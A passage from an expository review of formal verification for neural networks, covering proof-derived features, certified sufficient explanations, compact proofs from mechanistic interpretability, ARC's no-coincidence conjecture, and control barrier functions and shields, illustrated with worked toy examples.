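Banerjee and colleagues then mapped how strongly the top-ranked neuron responds to each pixel. In ordinarily trained networks, it responded to several background pixels as well as to the object. In networks trained on deliberately altered images, it responded less to the background. Networks trained to be easy to certify filtered out most of the background, but also parts of the object. All of these networks had passed the same kind of robustness check, so someone who received only the verdicts could not have told them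 apart. A developer might well want to know that a classifier that passed the check still responds partly to the background.

But the evidence for this finding is fairly thin. It rests on looking at maps for representative images, and neither version of the paper reports how often the pattern occurs. In the 2023 version, the proof only determined which neuron to map. The map came from running the network on sample images, which can be done for any neuron without a proof.

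### Which inputs settle a prediction?

Solvers can also explain a single prediction by identifying inputs that determine it. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call a set of inputs a sufficient explanation if fixing their values guarantees the same predicted class, however the other inputs vary within a permitted distance. The explanation is minimal if removing any one input from the set breaks the guarantee.

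An alarm has three sensors, A, B and C, each reading 0 or 1. A counts double, and the alarm sounds when the total is at least 2. It is now sounding, with all three sensors at 1. The standard algorithm starts with every sensor in the explanation and goes through them one at a time, freeing a sensor to take either value if the alarm would still be certain to sound. If it begins with A, it can free A because B and C still add up to 2. It can't then free B, because A and B might both read 0 and leave a total of 1, and the same goes for C. The explanation is therefore B and C.

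If the algorithm tries C first and then B, it can free both, because A is enough by itself, and the explanation is then A. Both explanations are minimal because nothing can be left out of either, but only A is the smallest possible. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of minimality, and *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that one input can have several minimal explanations.

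An explanation of this kind can come with its own certificate. One UNSAT proof shows that the final set is sufficient, and a counterexample for each member shows that it can't be removed. The recipient can check these without repeating the search. If freeing one input while the others stay fixed can change the prediction, that input belongs to every sufficient explanation, regardless of the search order. None of the alarm's sensors meets this condition.

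Faster methods estimate sufficiency from samples, but they do it poorly. Bassan and colleagues tested two of them, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each of three collections. At best, 25% of a method's explanations were actually sufficient, and for small colour photographs the figures were 3% and 0%.

Guaranteed explanations are slow to compute because the algorithm needs about one solver query per input, and an image has many inputs. The standard algorithm took an average of 208 seconds for a handwritten digit and about six and a half hours for a traffic sign. Bassan and colleagues reduced this to 122 seconds and just under three hours by merging similar neurons into a smaller network. They built the smaller network so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original, and restored neurons only where it was too imprecise.

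De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested the standard method on a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, giving the solver 60 seconds per query. The method took more than seven hours per image on average across three colour photographs. When a query runs out of time, the method adds the input to the explanation. It found no counterexamples, so nothing showed that any of the inputs it listed was necessary.

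Their alternative sorts inputs into those the solver proved irrelevant, those for which it found a counterexample, and those it could not settle. It also lets the unsettled inputs vary while it tests later ones, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The method took under two hours per photograph, and on average it found counterexamples for 467 inputs and left 266 unsettled.

The two methods can identify different inputs as important. For a nine-input network that diagnoses breast cancer, the standard explanation consisted of inputs 6, 7 and 9, but it included 7 and 9 only because the solver ran out of time on them. The new method found counterexamples for inputs 6, 8 and 9, although the standard method had treated 8 as irrelevant.

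*FAME* (2026) uses approximate analysis to explain a larger type of image classifier, for which exact explanations are impractical, and measures how far its explanations may be from minimal. Even an exact explanation identifies only the pixels that settle one prediction, not how the network combines them.

### Putting certificates into words

People who have to act on a certificate may not be able to read it. In *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) trained a small neural model to describe certificates in English for auditors and compliance officers. The certificates came from checks on financial workflows at J.P. Morgan, not on neural networks. A typical certificate lists either the steps by which a case can reach a particular state or a set of states that a process can never leave.

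To test a description, a second model tries to reconstruct the certificate from the description alone, and an ordinary program compares the result with the original. The description fails if the reconstruction contains any wrong fact. Descriptions of 42 of the 420 test certificates (10%) failed. Of these, 20 put a state in the wrong role, such as the wrong stage of the argument, 14 left states out, and 8 misdescribed the structure.

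The 10% figure depends on choosing among 37 ways of generating the text. With the best single setting, 38% failed. On sentence patterns missing from its training data, the system failed about 18% of the time. General-purpose language models failed at least 24% of the time, but without the same selection from many versions, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

The test can err in both directions. The second model failed on 3.6% of descriptions known to be correct, so some of the 42 may have been correct too. It might also reconstruct the right certificate from a misleading description, and Rodriguez and colleagues could not fully rule this out. They report that the staff who own the workflows found the descriptions understandable, but have not yet run a formal study with readers.

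A small omission can matter a lot, as the water tank from the second section shows. Suppose the tank starts empty, and the pump adds 3 litres when the level is 5 litres or below and removes 3 litres otherwise. The level rises from 0 to 3, then alternates between 6 and 3. A certificate that the tank never overflows can be the set {0, 3, 6}, because every step from a level in the set leads to another level in the set. If a description of the certificate omits 6, the argument fails because the pump takes the level from 3 to 6, which is outside the described set.

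The certificate is still valid in that case, and the tank is still safe, but the recipient has read an argument that proves nothing and that the checker has not verified. Anyone who relies on the text must again trust a complicated program, this time the one that wrote it. The comparison program can flag descriptions that fail the reconstruction test before anyone reads them. If a description passes, it is sensible to use it as a guide to the certificate but still rely on the certificate as evidence.

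### One property, many proofs

A more basic objection is that a true property usually has many proofs, so the one a recipient gets may reflect the solver's method more than the network. For example, the toy network's three-leaf certificate uses the ranges of x1 and x2 in two leaves, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the network is safe because x1 is always larger than x2.

Here is another certificate for the same property, with only two leaves. One is the old leaf where the second ReLU is inactive, which never needed the split on the first. In the other, the second ReLU is active, so b2 − f2 = 0. Adding this to the equations −2·f1 − b2 = 0 and f2 − y = 0 gives

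−2·f1 − y = 0.

Because f1 is never negative, the left side is at most −0.25, so this is impossible. The proof doesn't mention x1 or x2. A reader would conclude that the network is safe because the weight of −2 prevents b2 from being positive.

Banerjee and colleagues accept that their proof features depend on the solver, and that two networks with identical outputs can have different proofs if their internal designs differ. But they found considerable agreement between solvers. In the 2023 version, proofs from two solvers had the same top-ranked neuron in at least 97.9% of cases and exactly the same set of neurons in 82% to 97%, depending on the network and the images. In the 2024 version, which compared four solvers, the top neuron matched in more than 95% of cases.

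This evidence is weaker than it appears because the comparisons include only properties that both solvers could prove. A neuron's rank also depends on its weight multiplied by the largest value in its range. The weight is the same for every solver, so two solvers can agree on the ranking even when their ranges differ.

Proofs are still informative despite this objection. A valid proof cannot rest on a false claim about the network, and x1 really is always larger than x2 in the permitted range. The solver only influences which true facts appear in the proof. Safety need not depend on those facts, and one can test whether it does by changing them. If x1 and x2 may take any values, the toy network is still safe. If the weight becomes 2 instead, y lies between 2 and 8 for the permitted inputs, so the network is again safe. But with both changes, the input (0.15, 0) gives y = 0.3, which violates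 the property.

Either the input ranges or the negative weight is enough to keep the output safe, and each certificate shows only one of these reasons. Someone who understands how a network computes its answers can choose which reason to base the proof on, rather than accept whichever one the solver finds.

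## Does understanding a network make its proofs shorter?

Anyone who notices what the weight of −2 does in the toy network can find the two-leaf certificate, which is shorter than the solver's three-leaf one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether understanding also shortens proofs about trained networks. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's weights what procedure it follows. They usually support their explanations with experiments. Gross and colleagues turned theirs into proofs, whereas SuPFEx searches a finished proof for the neurons that matter in it.

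### From an account to a guaranteed score

Each of these proofs shows that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain fraction of all inputs. The proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network with the same architecture, this number never exceeds that network's true accuracy. A recipient checks the argument once, then runs the program on the weights to get a guaranteed lower bound on accuracy.

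Because the argument covers every such network, a mistaken account can't produce a false bound. Suppose someone believes that a network ignores the order of its inputs. The program calculates how much the order could matter and assumes the worst about that effect. If the belief is right, the effect is small and the bound stays high, whereas a wrong belief lowers the bound but leaves it true.

Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. A lower bound of 0% on accuracy needs no operations, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous number of them. A good account of the network should give a bound close to the true accuracy with far fewer operations.

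### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks in the study take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and are trained to output the largest. They are small transformers, the type of network used in today's language models, with one attention head. An attention head gives each number in the sequence a share of its attention and combines information from the numbers in those proportions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of sequences.

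The networks all use much the same method. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. In the sequence 20, 21, 22, 23, the largest number therefore gets about 71% of the attention. The head then copies what it attends to into the output, so the largest number usually gets the highest score. The output hardly depends on the order of the numbers or on the direct path, a connection through which the last number affects the output without going through the head.

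A brute-force proof uses none of this and runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. Each extra number in the sequence would multiply the work by more than 64.

The next proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. In the sequence 5, 17, 30, 8, the network has to pick out 30, and 5 and 17 can interfere. The proof tests simpler sequences that contain 30, 8 and only one of those two numbers. A mixture of 5 and 17 can't interfere more than the worse of them alone, so if the network gets all the simpler sequences right, it also gets the original right. The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of permitted values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees 95.31% accuracy. Most of the missing 4.6 percentage points are sequences that the network gets right but the proof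 doesn't cover.

"Sub-cubic" proofs, which take less computation, treat all numbers well below the maximum as a group and assume the worst about its members. This weakens the bound only slightly when the head gives small numbers little attention. These proofs also find the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can weaken the bound much more. Suppose two parts contribute to the right answer's lead over a wrong one. When the last number is odd, the first part contributes 10 and the second 0. When it is even, the first contributes 0 and the second 10. The second part's contribution also varies by up to 1 either way. The lead is always at least 9, but adding the separate worst cases, 0 and −1, gives a lower bound of −1, which doesn't prove that the right answer wins.

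The remedy is to move the second part's average, which is 0 or 10 depending on the last number, into the first part before looking for the worst cases. The worst cases are then 10 and −1, and the proof recovers the correct minimum of 9. This works well when one part depends strongly on the shared number and only weakly on anything else, so knowing where to use it requires knowing something about the network.

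Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with the counts of operations and unexplained numbers rounded to powers of 2.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
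| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The last column measures how little a proof assumes about the mechanism. It counts the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure are right. For brute force, the count is 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion. Proofs with lower counts were generally shorter. This is partly true by construction, since a proof has to deal with whatever its assumptions leave open.

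The proof in the final row uses simpler descriptions of the attention and the direct path, but it takes about as many operations as the ordinary sub-cubic proof and guarantees much less. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound the copying step in few operations, apparently because they didn't fully understand how the network copies.

The bounds also give some indication of how well an account fits the network. According to the account, the attention scores follow a single pattern that depends on the size of the number attended to. It is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the scores. Among proofs that relied on this pattern, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that followed it more closely, even when the proofs were equally long.

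A poor bound is weaker evidence against an account, because the bound depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof as well as on the account. The averaging trick doubles the accuracy that the sub-cubic proof guarantees, even though the proof describes the same mechanism and takes about the same amount of compute with or without it.

### Small errors in the worst case

The biggest obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, which are grids of numbers. Replacing the product with its main pattern causes only a small error. A proof would need less computation if it simplified each matrix first and never multiplied them out, but it would then have to bound the combined effect of the small errors from all four simplifications. Without a known reason why these errors should cancel, the bound must allow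 for the case where they all push in the same direction.

Suppose each leftover is a grid of randomly chosen +1s and −1s. In these networks, each entry in the product of two such grids is a sum of 32 terms. The sum can be as large as 32, if all the terms have the same sign, but its typical size is about √32, or 5.7. Multiplying four grids together takes three multiplications, which raises the worst case to 32,768 and the typical size to about 181. In the actual networks, the worst-case error was also orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the accuracy bound useless.

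The problem is likely to get worse in deeper networks, where errors pass through more layers. There may be no short explanation of why random errors don't line up, other than that they are random. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones that describe the typical case.

### Estimates instead of guarantees

Suppose two neurons are each active on half of a network's inputs. From this alone, one can prove that both are active together on between 0% and 50% of inputs. A heuristic estimate assumes the neurons are unrelated unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, which gives 25%. If someone later notices that both neurons respond to the same feature, the estimate may rise to 50%. The proved range is still correct, but the 25% estimate was wrong, and the calculation contained no sign of the error.

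The Alignment Research Center, which funded Gross and colleagues' study, wants to make such estimates for whole networks. It calls them mechanistic estimates because they come from the network's structure and not from a sample of its behaviour. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, concedes that "mechanistic" has no clear definition. The usual rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule matters for safety because a network may behave well in every test and still fail disastrously in a rare, untested situation.

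The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes a method for untrained networks that follows an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate, with an error of under 30%, some probabilities 100 times too small to measure by sampling with a similar amount of arithmetic. However, the method relies on random weights, and training creates structure that it doesn't track.

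The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how hard even tiny trained networks are to understand. It examines recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and are trained to find the position of the second-largest number. The smallest has 10 weights and reads two numbers. The difference between its two output scores is made up of six linear pieces. On four of them, the answer is always right. On the other two, the network weights the two inputs equally to within about 1 part in 2,048, so it errs only when they are very close. This analysis gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate it as accurately.

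For a network with 32 weights and sequences of three numbers, the researchers could roughly match the efficiency of sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries. They failed to do so for a network with 432 weights and sequences of ten. They could explain 5 of its 16 neurons, several of which track the largest number so far or the largest with one position left out. Most of the others had too many strong connections to separate. Approximation errors were also more serious for the more complex neurons, so the partial explanation didn't give a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

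### Does a surprising property always have a short explanation?

If a network can be safe without a reason that can be stated briefly, some networks will have neither a short proof nor a good heuristic argument. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, there should be an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

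Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits and is reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. P has the same form as a safety property, where X is the set of inputs that end in n zeros and S is the set of outputs that don't.

A circuit that scrambles its input thoroughly is extremely unlikely to have property P. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would therefore expect about 1,024 violations, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because the final zeros become ones, which is obvious from the circuit's structure.

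The conjecture is that there is a checker V that reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input), and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit C that has property P, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, V does not accept any π.

The checker may therefore accept advice for as many as 1% of random circuits, although far fewer have property P, so the advice is weaker than a certificate. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n should have one violation on average. About 37% of such circuits have none, and so have property P. The checker has to accept advice for these, even if the untouched bits are the only structure anyone can identify. But advice that describes only those bits also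 fits the other 63%, so a recipient who took accepted advice as proof of safety would be wrong about most of these circuits.

This tolerance also makes the conjecture plausible. If the figure were 100%, the statement would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would give every UNSAT answer about a logical formula a reasonably short proof. Most complexity theorists and the conjecture's proposers think this equality is false. With 99%, the checker only has to detect structure that could produce the property and that random circuits usually lack.

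The evidence for the conjecture is limited. Its proposers report, in comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that small circuits chosen at random from those with property P had very obvious structure. They also proved a similar principle for graphs with far more triangles than chance would produce, but they consider that setting too simple to be informative. They rely mainly on the general experience that mathematicians eventually find reasons for surprising patterns.

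Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most true statements about programs have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, if an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no shorter explanation than running it. The proposers replied that with so many programs, some are bound to do this by chance. But property P is so improbable that one wouldn't expect chance to produce it in any circuit. This answers the example well, but it assumes that a circuit without describable structure behaves like a random one, which is close to what the conjecture is meant to establish.

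Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture. The Alignment Research Center suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they can't rule out a circuit that has the property purely by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025), a follow-up post, argues that the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption.

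Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks, in which the surprising property is that none of a set of inputs makes every output negative. This is surprising only if the outputs for different inputs are nearly independent. Their theorem, which covers wide, deep networks with random weights but not trained networks, shows that this requires the function at each node to be nonlinear and to average zero over a bell curve. ReLU fails because its outputs for different inputs become more alike with depth, but subtracting about 0.4 from it fixes this. If the conjecture is true, they would take that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If it is false, they would take that as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common.

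Even if short advice always exists, someone has to find it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, the center's executive director, says it is very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. But he thinks it more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than finding the behaviour through training.

### What a short proof adds

The brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy of the network that finds the largest number, but doesn't show how the network achieves it. The cubic proof also shows that distractors can't do more harm together than the worst of them does alone. Another proof replaces the direct path's effect with its average over all possible last numbers. This hardly changes the bound, which shows that the last number has little influence through that path.

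However, Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism with ordinary interpretability methods before writing proofs that used it. They acknowledge that the proofs didn't lead to "qualitatively novel insights". Their results are better evidence that understanding shortens proofs than that readers learn something new from a short proof.

A short proof can still help us choose between accounts of how a network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research teams produced plausible but incompatible accounts of the same network. They compare four interpretability methods by the standards philosophers of science apply to explanations, and find compact proofs promising because they meet many of these standards. If one account gives a much tighter bound than the other for the same amount of computation, that is a reason to prefer it, regardless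 of how convincing either sounds.

A short proof doesn't necessarily give insight. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, so length means little unless the bound is also good. A proof or advice string can also be short and still mean nothing to a person. The Alignment Research Center says it isn't looking for explanations people can understand, because it doesn't think it's safe to assume that the structures relevant to safety will be understandable.

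Recent work on estimates raises a similar doubt about efficiency. Under the center's matching sampling principle, which is still unproved, some mechanistic estimate always does at least as well as random sampling for the same amount of computation. The center's researchers had hoped that a mechanistic estimate could always beat sampling by a certain margin. They could then have searched for estimates that beat sampling by that margin, without having to define "mechanistic". Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to this stronger claim, though not to the matching sampling principle, and that they verified it in Lean. They also point out that quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random, often beat random sampling by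 the same margin, even though these methods require no understanding of what they measure.

One might instead judge insight by what a person can do with it. After analysing the network with 10 weights, the center's researchers wrote down weights by hand that make no mistakes. For the next network, they raised the accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%. But a person can find a better way to do a task without learning how the trained network does it. For sequences of ten numbers, the researchers designed a network by hand that gets 99%, while the trained network gets 95.3%, and they could not explain most of the trained network's neurons.

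## When does a certificate also supply an algorithm?

Researchers who understood a small network could write better weights by hand. Some certificates spare the recipient that work because a program can use them directly to choose actions. Most of these certificates concern systems that act over time, such as a robot, a car or the pump in the second section.

At each moment such a system is in a state, which might consist of a position and a speed. A controller, often a neural network, outputs an action, and the dynamics determine the next state. A safety property now requires every run that starts in a given set to stay acceptable forever. No solver can check every run individually, since there are infinitely many starting states and a run may never end. A certificate function reduces the problem to checking conditions on single states. It assigns a number to each state, and if its conditions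 hold throughout a suitable region, they establish the safety property for every run that starts there.

### How a condition on states settles whole runs

Engineers use Lyapunov functions to prove stability, meaning that a system returns to a chosen resting state, or equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V behaves like stored energy that keeps draining away. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give two conditions for a system that moves in steps:

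- V is 0 at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else.
- Each step reduces V by at least a fixed fraction κ of its current value.

Suppose each step replaces a number x with x², so that 0 is an equilibrium. Take V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1. The second condition is then x² ≤ 0.9·|x|, which holds whenever |x| is at most 0.9. A run that starts in this range stays in it, because V only falls, so the condition holds at every step. After 44 steps, V is below 1% of its starting value. We can compute this deadline from κ, whereas the second section described quantities that must settle at a time nobody can compute.

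Solvers usually check the condition on a box of states, but a run could leave the box while V is still falling. Let the box contain the points (x, y) with x and y between −1 and 1, and let V = x² + 0.01·y². A step from (0.9, 0.9) to (0, 1.5) lowers V from 0.82 to 0.02 but ends outside the box, where the solver hasn't checked the condition. The remedy is to guarantee stability only for states where V is lower than it is anywhere outside the box. Here V must be below 0.01, which leaves a thin ellipse covering about 8% of the box.

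A rounder V would waste less. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained V as a neural network whose design limits how stretched V can be. For a pendulum, the guaranteed region had an area of 1,511 under the tightest limit they tried and 232 under the loosest. The pattern was less regular for a vehicle following a circular path, and they ran each setting only once.

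Safety doesn't require the system to come to rest, only to stay within a safe set. A barrier function h is at least 0 inside that set and negative outside. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition on how fast h may fall. In its simplest form, with a positive number α, it is

dh/dt ≥ −α·h.

On the boundary h is 0, so it can't fall. Inside the set h may fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller. After a time t it is still at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never reaches 0.

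An older version of the condition required that h never decrease anywhere in the set. If h measures how far a car is from the edge of its lane, that rule would forbid a car in the middle from drifting even slightly to one side. Nagumo's theorem shows that h only has to be kept from decreasing at the boundary. Ames and colleagues still impose their condition on the whole set, because doing so leads to control laws that change gradually and gives some protection against errors in the model.

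### Certifying that a safe action exists

A certificate for a fixed controller proves that the controller's action meets the condition in every safe state, while a control barrier function proves that every safe state has some permitted action that meets it. As with the pump in the second section, the recipient has to find an action only when the controller isn't fixed in advance. A computer can test any proposed action against the condition, so the recipient doesn't need proof mining to extract one.

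Consider a point on a line whose speed u we can choose, so that dx/dt = u, with u between −1 and 1. The point must stay between −1 and 1. Let h(x) = 1 − x², which is 0 at both ends. As the point moves, h changes at the rate −2xu, so with α = 1 the condition is

−2xu ≥ −(1 − x²).

Standing still (u = 0) satisfies this at every safe x, so h is a control barrier function.

Suppose the point is at x = 0.9 and a controller proposes u = 1. The condition becomes −1.8u ≥ −0.19, so u can be at most 0.19/1.8, or about 0.106. A safety filter cuts the proposed speed to that value. It would leave a proposal of −1 unchanged, because that moves the point away from the nearer edge. The filter allows full speed to the right up to about x = 0.41, a speed of 0.75 at x = 0.5, and no rightward motion at x = 1. If the controller keeps proposing u = 1, the point approaches the edge without reaching it. One unit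 of time after passing 0.9, it is at 0.964.

The value of α determines how early the filter intervenes. With α = 10, the filter would allow full speed until x = 0.905 and then brake hard.

When an action consists of several numbers, the filter looks for the permitted action with the smallest squared distance from the proposed one. This optimisation problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that the answer has an explicit formula when there is a single barrier function. The proposed action can come from any controller, including an unverified neural network.

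Someone still has to prove that a suitable action exists in every safe state, and trying all actions in all states is impossible. Li and colleagues use the fact that, for many systems, the condition is linear in the action. The best action then lies at a corner of the permitted set, so the solver only has to check the corners. In the example, the corners are u = −1 and u = 1, and at every x at least one of them moves the point towards the centre or leaves it safely inside.

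Ames and colleagues tested their filter in simulations of adaptive cruise control, where a driver may set a higher speed than that of the car in front. They treated the safe distance as a hard constraint and the desired speed as a soft one, so the car approaches the desired speed only as far as the safe distance allows.

### Using a fixed controller as a backup

A certificate for a fixed controller can also supply a filter, although a cruder one. The recipient uses the certified controller as a backup and lets another controller propose actions. If a proposed action leads to a state in the certified set, the filter allows it. Otherwise the filter uses the backup's action, which the certificate guarantees will lead to a state in the set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe this method in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*.

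In the water tank example, the recipient can use the certificate to filter another controller's actions. The certificate was {0, 3, 6}, the levels that the pump reaches from an empty tank. If the other controller proposes removing water at 3 litres, the level would fall to 0, which is in the set, so the filter allows it. If it proposes adding water at 6 litres, the level would rise to 9, which is not in the set, so the filter follows the pump's own rule and removes water instead.

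Nine litres would have been safe, so the filter was stricter than it needed to be. The full set of levels from 0 to 10 is also a valid certificate for this pump, and a filter based on it would allow the action. Filters based on different certificates for the same verdict can therefore differ in which actions they allow the other controller to take. The verdict alone, that the pump is safe when it starts with an empty tank, isn't enough to build a filter, because the recipient can't learn from it which other levels the pump can safely take over from.

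### Shields

When a system has finitely many states, the search for safe actions becomes a game between the controller and its environment. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) defines the winning region as the set of states from which the controller has a strategy that always keeps the system safe, whatever the environment does.

Suppose a car has a speed of v cells per turn, where v is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and there are d empty cells between it and the car in front. Each turn, the controller raises the speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it the same, and the car then advances at the new speed. The car in front stays still or moves forward one cell. The cars crash if d becomes negative.

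To find the winning region, a program starts with every state that isn't a crash and deletes those from which a crash on the next turn may be unavoidable. At speed 3, braking still moves the car 2 cells, so the program deletes gaps of 0 and 1. At speed 2, it deletes a gap of 0. In the next round, it deletes a gap of 2 at speed 3, because braking could lead to speed 2 with a gap of 0, which it has already deleted. It then finds no more states to delete. The controller therefore needs a gap of at least 3 cells at speed 3 and at least 1 at speed 2. At lower speeds, any gap is enough.

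A shield blocks every action that could take the system out of the winning region. At speed 2 with a gap of 6, the car may accelerate, since the worst result is speed 3 with a gap of 3. At the same speed with a gap of 5, the shield blocks acceleration but lets the controller keep its speed or brake. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), the standard construction uses the most permissive winning strategy, which allows every action that keeps the system in the winning region.

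Shields are useful for controllers that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise have to crash to learn the consequences. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), a shield either gives the learning program a list of safe actions before each choice or checks the choice afterwards and replaces it if necessary. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that the guarantee covers training as well as later use, but only if the system starts in the winning region.

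Many environments are random, and refusing every action with any risk might leave nothing to do. Designers can instead limit the risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program learned to cross a small grid world where it could slip into lava. With risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded programs earned high rewards early in training and broke the safety rule only a few times. Without a shield, the program eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training, which its rewards alone would not have revealed.

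### When the filter has no good action to offer

The point on the line could stop instantly, which few machines can do. Now suppose that u is the acceleration, again between −1 and 1, and that the position x must not exceed 1. The function 1 − x² no longer works, because at x = 0.9 and a speed of 1 it falls at a rate of 1.8 whatever acceleration the controller chooses.

The braking distance in Komendantskaya's car example, which is v²/2 when B = 1, gives a suitable function, h = 1 − x − v²/2. At x = 0.9 and a speed of 1, h is −0.4, so the machine is still within bounds but can no longer stop in time. At the same position and a speed of 0.4, h is 0.02 and the condition (with α = 1) requires u to be −0.95 or lower, which is almost full braking.

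If the brakes can only reach −0.5, no available action satisfies the condition and the quadratic program has no solution. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) lists limits on actions as one of the two main challenges in using such filters; the other is finding a suitable function. For systems with linear dynamics, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, derive certificates that the filter will have a solution throughout a given region, which an engineer can compute before using the filter.

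Filters and shields also predict the effect of each action from a model of the dynamics, so the guarantee can fail if the model is wrong. If an unexpected wind adds 0.2 to the velocity of the point on the line and the controller keeps proposing u = 1, the point settles at about x = 1.22, outside the safe set. A designer who expects wind of up to 0.2 can require the condition to hold in the worst case, which lowers the largest permitted u at x = 0.9 from 0.106 to −0.094.

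A filter can also keep a system safe but stop it from doing its job. Suppose a robot heads straight for its goal and a round obstacle is centered on its path. When the robot reaches the obstacle's edge, its proposed movement points directly into the obstacle. The smallest change that keeps the robot safe is to cancel that movement, so the robot stops there permanently and never reaches its goal.

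In this example, a slight push to one side would free the robot, because part of the proposed movement would then point along the edge. In other cases a slight push may not be enough. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) warns that a filter can create several unwanted resting points, some of which attract the system from nearby states, even if the original controller would have reached the goal from everywhere. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies filtered systems that circle for ever or move away without limit. A barrier function certifies only that the system stays in the safe set, so a recipient who also wants the system to reach a goal needs a certificate for that.

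### Certifying success when chance is involved

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for both requirements in systems with random disturbances. It proves that a given controller reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state, with at least a chosen probability p. They call it a reach-avoid supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present one.) It is a continuous function V on the states with four properties:

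- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
- Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after one step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed positive amount.

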